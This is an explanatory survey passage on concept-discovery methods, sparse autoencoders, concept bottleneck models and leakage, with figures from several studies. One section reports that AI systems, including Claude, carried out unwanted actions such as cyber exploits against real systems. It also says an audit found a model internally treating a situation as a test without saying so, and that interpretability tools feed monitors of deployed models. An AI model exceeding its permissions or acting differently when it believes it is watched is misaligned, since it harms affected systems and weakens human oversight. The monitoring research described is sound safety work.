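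An earlier factorisation method by Zhang and colleagues worked on separate positions in the picture and, according to *CRAFT*, treated grass at the bottom and grass at the top as different concepts. CRAFT first averages each channel over the whole crop. If a concept is still hard to understand, it takes the 10% of crops with the highest weight for that concept and factors their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts. Volunteers looked at five crops and tried to spot the one from a different concept, which they would get right 20% of the time by guessing. Machine learning experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original concepts and 75% with the finer ones. For other people, the figures were 61% and 67%, and only this improvement was statistically significant.

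TCAV measures a concept's importance by the slope at one point. CRAFT instead multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, the average share of the output's variance that remains when all the other multipliers are fixed:

S_i = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(Y).

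Suppose that the "chain saw" logit for the third crop is three times the blade's weight plus the trunk's weight. Their contributions to the logit's variance are then in the ratio 3² to 1², so the blade has an index of 0.9 and the trunk 0.1, whereas TCAV would count both as positive. But the index has no sign, so a concept that lowers the logit can also have a high index.

The main evidence for CRAFT is a test of whether explanations help people predict a network's output. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and explanations, then guessed its predictions for new images. The table shows the average accuracy over three sessions.

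| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Red foxes and kit foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heat maps (Grad-CAM) | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, with a heat map for each concept | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky task tested whether people can identify a bias in a classifier, and CRAFT helped most there. In the fox task, which concerned more complex failures, people did better with no explanation than with any explanation in the table. Discovered concepts can therefore be very informative, but the benefit depends on the task.

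### Sparse autoencoders: one dictionary for everything

ACE and CRAFT usually search for the concepts of one class. A sparse autoencoder, which Labroo and colleagues used in their audit of speaking tests, learns one large dictionary for all the inputs a network receives. It has an encoder, which turns the activations a into a longer list z, and a decoder, which tries to reconstruct the activations from that list:

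z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z corresponds to one column of W_dec, which is a direction in the layer's activations, and the entry's value is the amount of that direction in the input. Training minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + λR(z),

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using too many entries. In the basic version, R(z) is the sum of the entries of z.

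Suppose a layer has activations (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations with 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, at a penalty of 2.8λ, or with 2 of the third, at a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favors the third direction, which was the "striped" vector in earlier examples. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies a dictionary of 16,384 directions for the language model GPT-2, of which 64 are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

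Factorisation finds a few directions that together summarise many activations. A sparse autoencoder can have many more directions than the layer has neurons, because each input uses only a few of them. This makes it attractive, since a single autoencoder could supply concepts for many classes and tasks.

### Describing a dataset with discovered concepts

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) tested this kind of reuse by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs, then using its dictionary to describe other image collections. The autoencoder processes each small patch of a picture separately. A picture's score for a concept is the average activation of that concept's dictionary entry over all patches, and the activations of individual patches show roughly where the concept is.

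ConceptScope aims to find concepts that accompany a class without defining it. About 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% are underwater, so a classifier may learn to rely on sand. ConceptScope covers the part of a picture that shows a concept and uses CLIP to measure how well the rest matches the class name, then repeats the measurement with only that part visible. If the match is 0.30 for the whole picture, 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell, the shell's necessity is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 and its sufficiency is 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.9. A concept counts as a target if the average of these two values is well above the mean for the class. All other concepts are context, and those that are unusually strong in the class count as biases. The threshold for a bias is relative to the other context concepts, so a class may be assigned one even if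 its pictures are fairly varied.

Choi and Lim used three image collections with known biases to check whether the ten pictures that scored highest for a suspected bias showed it. All the pictures did on Waterbirds (birds on land or water) and CelebA (faces), where two earlier methods also reached 100%. On the harder NICO++, 73–74% did, compared with 60–67% for the best earlier method. Choi and Lim also found associations that nobody had labelled, such as necklaces with mannequins and New York City with ice rinks.

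They then used the concepts to test robustness without collecting a new dataset. They divided ImageNet's test pictures by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than in the average training picture, and measured the accuracy of 34 classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong, lower when only the bias concept was weak, lower still when only the target concept was weak, and lowest when both were weak. The order was the same for ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of sketches. The drop when only the bias concept is weak is the most informative, because the object is still clearly present. Pictures with a weak target concept may just be harder, for example because the turtle is small or partly hidden.

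These results concern CLIP's concepts and the classifiers' accuracy, so they do not show that any of the 34 classifiers represents "beach" as CLIP does, or at all.

### Do two training runs find the same concepts?

The dictionary a sparse autoencoder learns can depend on its random starting weights. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different entries even when only the random seed differs.

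To measure this for individual entries, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, an angle of at most 46 degrees. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

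The unstable entries were active less often and were less important. Removing unstable entries did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable entries also tended to respond to spelling instead of meaning. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic descriptions of 38.9% of unstable entries and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%.

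This level of agreement depends on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of entries were stable across seeds when k was 64 and about 56% when k was 128. When k was 256, almost none were stable, regardless of the amount of training data. It is still possible to estimate which entries are stable after training only one autoencoder. Six statistics from a single run predicted stability with an AUC of 0.869, and the most useful one reported was how crowded an entry's neighbourhood is with similar entries.

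Two entries with similar decoder directions can still be active for different inputs, because the encoder determines when an entry is active. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore also uses a stricter test, which counts an entry as shared only if both its encoder and decoder weights match.

Unstable entries can still carry information, because together they may describe the same space in different runs. Suppose that one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no entry reappears under the 0.7 rule. But either set can be combined to produce any direction in the other, so both describe the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the individual unstable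 entries differed between runs but together covered largely the same space.

This is only partly reassuring for a concept library, because people name individual entries. If "grass" is one entry in the first run and a mixture of three in the second, the name does not carry over even though the information does. Gerasimov and colleagues propose pooling the entries from several runs, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the entries that reappear most often. This dictionary reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

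### Do two datasets give the same concepts?

The data stayed the same within each of these comparisons, much as the concept images did across the 500 runs of a TCAV test. A coincidence in the data, such as sheep often appearing on grass, can therefore produce the same misleading entry in every run.

Discovery methods also need a dataset, and the concepts they find may change with it. In the ACE example, the method keeps asphalt as a concept for police vans because nearly every picture shows it. If someone ran ACE on the same network with pictures of police vans parked in fields, it would keep grass and discard asphalt. Both lists would correctly describe patterns in the activations, but for different sets of pictures.

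The problem is harder to see in factorisation. Suppose a second collection contains no picture of a blade on its own, and its crops have the activations (0, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 4). Combined with "trunk", the "blade" direction (2, 0, 1) still reproduces them exactly, but so does (2, 1, 2), which stands for a blade in front of a trunk. The data give no reason to prefer either direction. The first collection ruled out the mixed direction because its saw blade crop contained no trunk. Using the mixed direction as the concept vector for "blade" is the same kind of error as using a CAV for "bed" that includes lamps. *CRAFT* acknowledges that such factorisations are generally not unique.

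A large dictionary should be less vulnerable, because its training data can include blades with and without trunks. Choi and Lim's ImageNet dictionary worked on collections of food and scenes without retraining. They attribute this to the wide range of concepts CLIP had already learned, and to the autoencoder being trained without ImageNet's class labels. For medical images, they recommend training the autoencoder on the new domain, perhaps with a different underlying model. Their dictionary also did worse on textures and on emotions in faces than on objects. Discovered concepts can therefore be broad, but they are limited to what the network and the training data cover.

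It is harder to show that a discovered entry detects a concept better than a supervised CAV. Choi and Lim used dictionary entries to detect labelled attributes in six collections and obtained an average F1 score of 0.72 (F1 combines the share of flagged images that have the attribute with the share of images with the attribute that are flagged). The better of two methods based on written captions scored 0.58. However, they chose the best entry and threshold for each attribute using labels from the same collection they tested on. This gave the entries an advantage over the captions and meant they did not have to transfer to a new domain. Choi and Lim also did not compare the entries with a CAV trained on the same labels. A fair test would be to choose the entry for "cat" and train the CAV on one collection, then compare both on another. Even then, better detection would not guarantee a better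 explanation, as the audit by Labroo and colleagues showed.

### Who names the concepts?

With ACE and CRAFT, the user names each concept by looking at example segments or crops and deciding what they have in common. The examples come from one dataset, so the name may be too narrow or too broad. If every crop for one direction shows a husky in snow, the user can't tell from the crops whether to call the direction "husky" or "snow".

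Choi and Lim automate this step. For each dictionary entry, they select the pictures that activate it most, mark the relevant regions, and ask GPT-4o, a language model that accepts pictures, for a short description. They do not use these descriptions to sort concepts into targets and biases, so a wrong description would mislead a reader without changing the analysis.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) begins with the names instead. GPT-4o proposes attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a second model outlines them in the pictures. The method keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's pictures and the outlined regions cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. It then passes the outlined regions through the network, masking everything else at each layer so the background cannot influence the activations.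 The CAV is the average activation for 100 regions with the concept minus the average for 100 regions with other concepts.

To explain a prediction, ConEx maps where the activations agree with each CAV and multiplies each map by a conventional heat map for the predicted class. This leaves only regions that both contain the concept and influence the prediction. ConEx then weights each concept's map by how much the class's probability falls when the concept's region is blanked out, and adds the maps together.

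In one study, 58 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, another discovery method. ConEx also selected regions that affected predictions more. When the researchers revealed concepts in order of importance in a ResNet50, ConEx's average score was 51.2, compared with 48.2 for MCD and 44.9 for ACE. ConEx's CAVs had a similarity of 0.68 to held-out examples of their concepts, compared with 0.53 for ACE, but the researchers encoded those examples with ConEx's own masking technique, which may have raised ConEx's score.

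These are good results for outlined concepts, but they do not support the argument for discovery. Because a language model chose the list, ConEx can miss the same unexpected patterns a person would. GPT-4o would be unlikely to propose "ski pants" as an attribute of a shovel.

A plausible name is also weak evidence that a concept is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistics identified regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The paper points out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A useful control is therefore to run the same discovery method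 on an untrained copy of the network.

Researchers can also test a name by using it to make predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons of a language model and write descriptions of them. A second model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, but the researchers also had the model do the harder task of predicting the activation for each token. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

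### From a complete list to translation into text

Researchers built large dictionaries to break a network down into interpretable parts and explain how those parts produce its behaviour. This was long the main aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) explains why the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

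A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text has been more tractable. Safety work also needs answers now. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less about why they act as they do. Claude and other systems have carried out unwanted actions, including cyber exploits against real systems, and investigators need to know what led to them. Anthropic already uses these translation tools in monitors for deployed models, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

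*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these translation methods. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, with ordinary text in place of the list z. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a description, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction accurate. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

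This approach extracts and names concepts together, without a list fixed beforehand. But the training rewards only reconstruction, so it does not directly require the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore measured whether the descriptions contained correct information, such as a user's occupation, and found that they became more informative during training. A description also does not provide a fixed vector for "occupation" that someone could store in a library and compare across domains.

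Anthropic's team also develops the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a language model represents at intermediate layers. The version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, groups activations into clusters and mostly ignores those that give poor readings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change of direction a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring the results.

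Researchers at the company Goodfire have responded to the problems with dictionaries by returning to single neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field gave up on them too early. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and the usual explanation was that networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has neurons. Cammarata attributes most of this apparent mixing in one much-studied image classifier to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in a network with a better architecture but the same size and training data. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a single dominant role, and that switching off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations increased its prediction error by only 2.9%.

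If this is right, using neurons as the concepts removes one source of instability, because they are part of the network and do not depend on the random seed or data used to train a second model. Their descriptions can still change with the probe dataset, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found.

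## The case for building concepts into the model

Researchers attach CAVs, dictionary entries and neuron descriptions to a network after training, so these explanations may not match what the network computes. Advocates of concept bottleneck models (CBMs) therefore make the concepts part of the computation. A CBM predicts the class of an image from the concepts alone, so they should be the real basis of the prediction.

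A network that isn't trained on the concepts may also represent them poorly. *Concept Bottleneck Models* compares an ordinary classifier of bird species with bottleneck models trained on 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Linear classifiers predicting the attributes from the ordinary network's activations got about 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

### From image to concepts to class

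The model has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the image x into one score per concept, and a class predictor f turns these scores into a class:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

To build one, researchers take an existing network, resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and train each neuron to match the labels for its concept. Every training image therefore needs concept labels as well as a class label. There are three ways to train the two parts:

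- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, and f learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two parts only meet when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, so it can adapt to g's mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising L_class + λL_concepts, where the two terms measure the errors in the class and in the concepts. With λ near zero this is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it resembles sequential training.

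A person can also correct a concept score while the model is in use. Suppose a model grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 with the formula

grade = 0.2 + 1.2 × (joint space narrowing) + 1.5 × (bone spur).

For one X-ray, the model scores narrowing at 0.5 and bone spur at 0.9, which gives a grade of 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.35 = 2.15. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact and sets its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. The correction affects only this X-ray, and the model may make the same mistake on the next one.

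*Concept Bottleneck Models* simulates such corrections by replacing scores with the true labels. Correcting two of ten concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These results assume an expert who makes no mistakes, and they also depend on how the model was trained. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, because its class predictor had learned from true values. In a joint model with a very small λ, corrections made the grades slightly less accurate.

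### What the bottleneck costs

The table gives the errors without any corrections. The knee column gives the root mean square error of the predicted grade, and the bird column gives the share of photographs assigned to the wrong one of 200 species.

| Model | Knee grade | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
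| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck does not reduce accuracy in grading knees, where radiologists themselves use the ten concepts to assign the grade. It reduces accuracy in identifying birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, avoided this drop in accuracy. During training, their model also predicts the species directly from the layers that produce the concept scores, although its final prediction still uses only the scores. They also added a training term to keep the representations of different concepts apart. The model identified 84.1% of the birds correctly, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary network. They explain that the extra prediction lets the model learn information about the species that the concepts may lack. But if the concept scores carry this information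 to the final prediction, they no longer represent only their concepts.

### Concepts without hand labelling

Few datasets have concept labels for every image, so later designs get their concepts from other sources. In the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (CBM), Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep a trained network fixed and store a bank of concept vectors for one of its layers. The score for a concept is (a · v) / (v · v), where a is the list of that layer's activations and v is the concept vector. Only the class predictor needs training, and a penalty sets many of its weights to zero.

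The vectors in the bank can be CAVs, each learned from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. If the network is CLIP, they can instead be CLIP's vectors for phrases from ConceptNet, such as "stripes". Using 527 such phrases raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 60.0%, which closed almost half of the gap that the Broden concepts had left. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil".

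A hybrid version of the bottleneck adds a second predictor, which reads all the activations, and sums its output with that of the concept-based predictor. It reached 68.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, about two percentage points below the original model. However, the second predictor lets information bypass the concepts, which undermines the main reason for building a bottleneck.

A language model can supply the concept names too. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the features that identify each class, things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed names that were too long, too similar to a class or to each other, or absent from the training images according to CLIP. They then trained a new layer so that each neuron's activation rises and falls with the similarity CLIP computes between the image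 and one of the names, and discarded neurons whose activations matched that similarity poorly.

This label-free CBM was the first to work at the scale of ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts. It classified 72.0% of the images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Part of the gap comes from allowing each class only 25 to 35 non-zero weights, since an ordinary network with a similar limit reached 74.4%. On bird images, the label-free model reached 74.3% and the ordinary network 76.7%.

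*DCBM* (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2024) starts from images instead of words. It takes about 50 training images per class and crops out regions found by a segmentation or detection model. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and k-means groups the vectors, usually into 2,048 clusters. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept vector. Each concept is then named with the common English word whose CLIP vector is closest to the centre, but the name doesn't affect the predictions. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a similar design, but takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder and names them with a multimodal language model. Both designs fit their concepts closely to one dataset, which may suit that dataset but makes the concepts less useful as a library shared across datasets.

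Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, built three of these models on the same version of CLIP. On ImageNet, the label-free model reached 75%, the post-hoc model 72% and DCBM 70%. On birds, the post-hoc model did best at 78%, followed by DCBM at 76% and the label-free model at 75%. A plain linear classifier on CLIP's activations did better than all three on both datasets, so the bottleneck still reduces accuracy.

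### Borrowing a concept library

A post-hoc CBM does not need concept labels for the data it classifies, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues claim that it can borrow a concept library from another dataset. Their best evidence comes from the eight skin concepts that they applied to two new collections. On the first, the post-hoc CBM had an AUC for malignancy of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. They write that it also matched the original on the second, but their table shows a considerable loss, from 0.821 to 0.736.

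They also tested whether the borrowed concepts could help repair a model. In one of ten cases, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. To correct for this, they deleted the weight connecting "dog" to "table" and enlarged the remaining weights to compensate. Over the ten cases, such edits raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0%, almost half of the gain from retraining on pictures like those in the test. In a second experiment, using CLIP's text vectors, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete. Their choices raised accuracy from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. The volunteers should have done no better than chance if the names had nothing to do with the vectors, so this is better evidence that the names fit than accuracy alone.

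Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model's concepts are meaningful, because meaningless ones can produce it too. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, the random vectors were nearly as accurate as an equal number of named concepts. The reason is that a class predictor can recover the layer's activations from the random scores and then classify the image as the original network would. For example, if a layer has activations a₁ and a₂, and two random concepts have the scores s₁ = a₁ + a₂ and s₂ = a₁ − a₂, then a₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and a₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/2. In a large layer, this works with fewer scores than neurons if the activations vary in only a limited number of directions.

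Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested borrowed concepts on computer-generated pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. They learned the concept vectors from visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns. The detectors were 98% accurate on those pictures and 77% accurate on the objects, but the complete model still classified the objects with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced its class predictor with the correct rule, which assigns an object to the class "red striped square" if it is red, striped and square, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained class predictor had learned to compensate for wrong concept scores, so an explanation based on those scores would have been wrong despite the model's accurate predictions.

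The same experiment shows that a concept's direction can carry over without its detector being accurate, and the reverse. Vectors learned from pictures of several objects, all striped, had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, yet the detectors were only 70% accurate on single objects. The thresholds were presumably wrong, because one striped object produces a weaker signal than several. Conversely, when the researchers trained label-free detectors on correct labels, 25% of which they had flipped at random, the vectors were almost perpendicular to the true directions (cosine similarity 0.02), but the detectors were 98% accurate.

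Random labelling errors do little harm because they tend to cancel out, but errors that follow a pattern in the activations distort the concept vector. For example, if CLIP labels every picture of water "boat", the "boat" vector will move towards water. Detectors trained on CLIP's labels for the generated objects were only 56% accurate. The pictures of these objects are unlike the photographs CLIP was trained on, so its labels are probably better for everyday scenes.

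### When a score contains more than its concept

The main objection to building concepts into the model is that the bottleneck may not restrict information as intended. This problem, called leakage, occurs when a concept score carries information about the class, or about other concepts, that the true concept label does not contain.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show that a bottleneck model's concept predictions can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, then trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always "no", so the concepts contained no information about the task and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

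Leakage can occur because the concept scores are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the two digits can receive different scores even though neither is a 4, and the class predictor can use the difference. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the model sequentially, so the concept predictor learned its scores without any information about odd and even digits. Leakage therefore does not require joint training, although joint training rewards it.

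In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained joint models to grade knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck. With the tenth concept, the joint model had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.80 for a predictor that received the concept's true value. The joint model's error with all ten concepts was 0.42, so that one score carried nearly as much information about the grade as all ten together. Sequential models had lower errors than the predictor with the true values for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09, although Margeloiu and colleagues describe the two as similar. This difference fits the result with the digits.

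Leakage is a serious problem when a concept detector is reused. Suppose a hospital takes the "bone spur" detector from a jointly trained knee model and uses it to predict which patients will recover well from an injury. If the detector's score mostly reflects the overall severity of arthritis, it may predict recovery well, and doctors would wrongly conclude that bone spurs matter. The detector may also fail on patients who have bone spurs but little arthritis. A CAV for "bed" that includes lamps has a similar fault, which comes from its example photographs. In the knee detector, the extra content can also come from the task the model was trained on.

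### When a score depends on the wrong part of the image

A detector can also rely on parts of the picture that do not show the concept. When Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps for the concept "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. Hiding parts of the picture is a more direct test, since heat maps can mislead.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out one part of a bird at a time and measured how much the concept scores changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model judges tail colour by looking at the tail, its score for tail colour should change when the tail is hidden but not when the head is.

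| Model and data | Concept's own part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Ordinary CBM, everyday objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |

It made almost no difference which part of a bird was hidden. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models infer tail colour from the head or body. The labels may encourage this, because *Concept Bottleneck Models* gives all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a model can get the tail colour right by recognising the species. The models for everyday objects depended more on the right region, probably because it is harder to predict whether a spoon is present from a bowl than to predict a bird's tail from its head.

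In another test, Raman and colleagues used pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape on the left was independent of the shape on the right. They searched for the most damaging change outside a concept's region and could move the scores of a seven-layer model across their full range. Such changes are unlikely to occur naturally, which makes this result less worrying. When they hid parts of the pictures instead, the same model's scores changed by 0.500 for the concept's own region and 0.052 for other regions.

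A "black tail" detector that responds to the head works as long as black heads and black tails occur together. It will be wrong for a species with a black head and a white tail, and a library that contains it would pass this error on to every new task. More varied training data should help. In experiments by Raman and colleagues, a concept's score varied less between images with the same true label when the training images contained more combinations of concepts.

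### Repairs, and a defence of leakage

The simplest repair for leakage is to round each score to yes or no before it reaches the class predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should, on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the class. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes models with such hard scores as free of leakage by definition, because the concept predictor learns separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, found that a moderate number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about the image. Rounding also doesn't fix a detector that looks at the wrong part of a bird.

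Other recent work measures leakage so that developers can compare designs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* uses mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A score ĉ leaks information about the class y if

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y),

where c is the true concept label. A similar comparison between pairs of concepts shows whether one score carries information about another concept.

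A low leakage score does not guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs. Leakage was highest, at 0.108, in a design that represents each concept as a probability distribution, compared with 0.052 in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. An energy-based design had almost none, 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

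*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage without estimating mutual information. The test gives each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, retrains the model, and measures its accuracy. The labels now carry no information about the class, so high accuracy would indicate leakage. The paper's proposed model, which accounts for how concepts occur together, showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. The label-free CBM leaked strongly because its class predictor uses continuous scores.

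Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check for borrowed libraries that requires no concept labels for the new data. They train a simple classifier to tell whether a list of activations comes from the library's images or from the new ones. The more easily it can tell them apart, the less reason there is to trust the borrowed vectors. Across their four collections of generated pictures, this measure correlated at over 0.9 with the detectors' actual errors. The theory behind it assumes that a single detector could work well on both datasets, which the check cannot establish.

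*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage, because most concept lists are incomplete. If a model has to identify reptiles and nobody has labelled "scales", a strict bottleneck cannot do the task well, and its concepts still cannot fully explain the class. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and the model still responds properly when concept scores are corrected. To encourage this, training should also penalise errors in predicting the class when all concept scores are set to their true values.

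This is a reasonable defence for a model with one task, where accuracy and useful corrections may matter more than pure concepts. It is less convincing for a library of concepts shared between tasks. Information that makes up for the missing "scales" label may help the model identify reptiles, but anyone who reused the "four legs" detector for another task would also get some of that information, mislabelled as "four legs".

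## Do concept explanations hold when the inputs come from a new domain?

A detector can also go wrong when the model and its task stay the same but the photographs come from a new source. Two studies of this situation seem to contradict each other, but both can be right because they measured different things. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that explanations from TCAV are "predominantly unaffected by domain shifts". Zhang and colleagues damaged photographs in ways that mimic faulty cameras and found that the highest-scoring concept changed in most of them.

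### Skin lesions from three collections

Schwinghammer and colleagues trained 48 models to distinguish harmless moles from melanoma, one for each combination of 16 network designs and three collections of skin photographs (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK). The collections differ in technical properties such as contrast and brightness, which depend on the equipment used. The concepts were eight signs from a checklist that dermatologists use. Three, such as a regular pigment network, point to a harmless mole, and five, such as a blue-whitish veil, point to melanoma.

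All the concept examples came from a fourth collection, which has 96 to 392 images of each sign. For every model and sign, the researchers learned 20 CAVs from different splits of this collection. The linear classifiers used to derive the CAVs had an average F1 score of 0.705 on held-out images from the same collection, compared with about 0.5 for classifiers trained on random labels. The researchers then computed each model's TCAV scores for photographs from its own training collection and from the other two.

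With two classes, this produces over 46,000 scores, so the researchers combined them. A sign of melanoma should raise the melanoma output and lower the output for a harmless mole. Its ideal TCAV score is therefore 1 for melanoma and 0 for a harmless mole. Where the ideal is 0, they replaced the score T with 1 − T. They then averaged over the 20 runs and over all the signs that point to the same diagnosis. The result, which they call a concept detection score, equals 1 if every sign always pushes the output in the direction a dermatologist would expect.

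These scores hardly depended on which collection the photographs came from. Among models trained on the same collection, the median score differed between photograph collections by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. Schwinghammer and colleagues also calculated the gap between each model's highest and lowest score across the collections. The median gap was between 0.013 and 0.030, depending on the training collection and the type of score. A few models had much larger gaps, up to 0.238, and the three largest were all in models trained on HAM10000.

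The training collection mattered more. Models trained on MSK had the lowest median scores throughout, especially for the signs of a harmless mole. Two hospitals that train their own models may therefore get different explanations, even if each model's explanations stay the same on the other hospital's photographs.

### Why the score may have had little room to change

The experiment used the same concept examples throughout, so it could not test whether different probe datasets give the same vectors. It also could not test whether the veil detector still finds veils in HAM10000, because none of the three collections has concept labels.

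Averaging may hide changes in single concepts. If the score for veils falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the score for irregular streaks rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the average over the five signs of melanoma stays the same. If only one of the five scores changes, by 0.25, the average moves by only 0.05. A dermatologist who asks about veils would need the separate scores.

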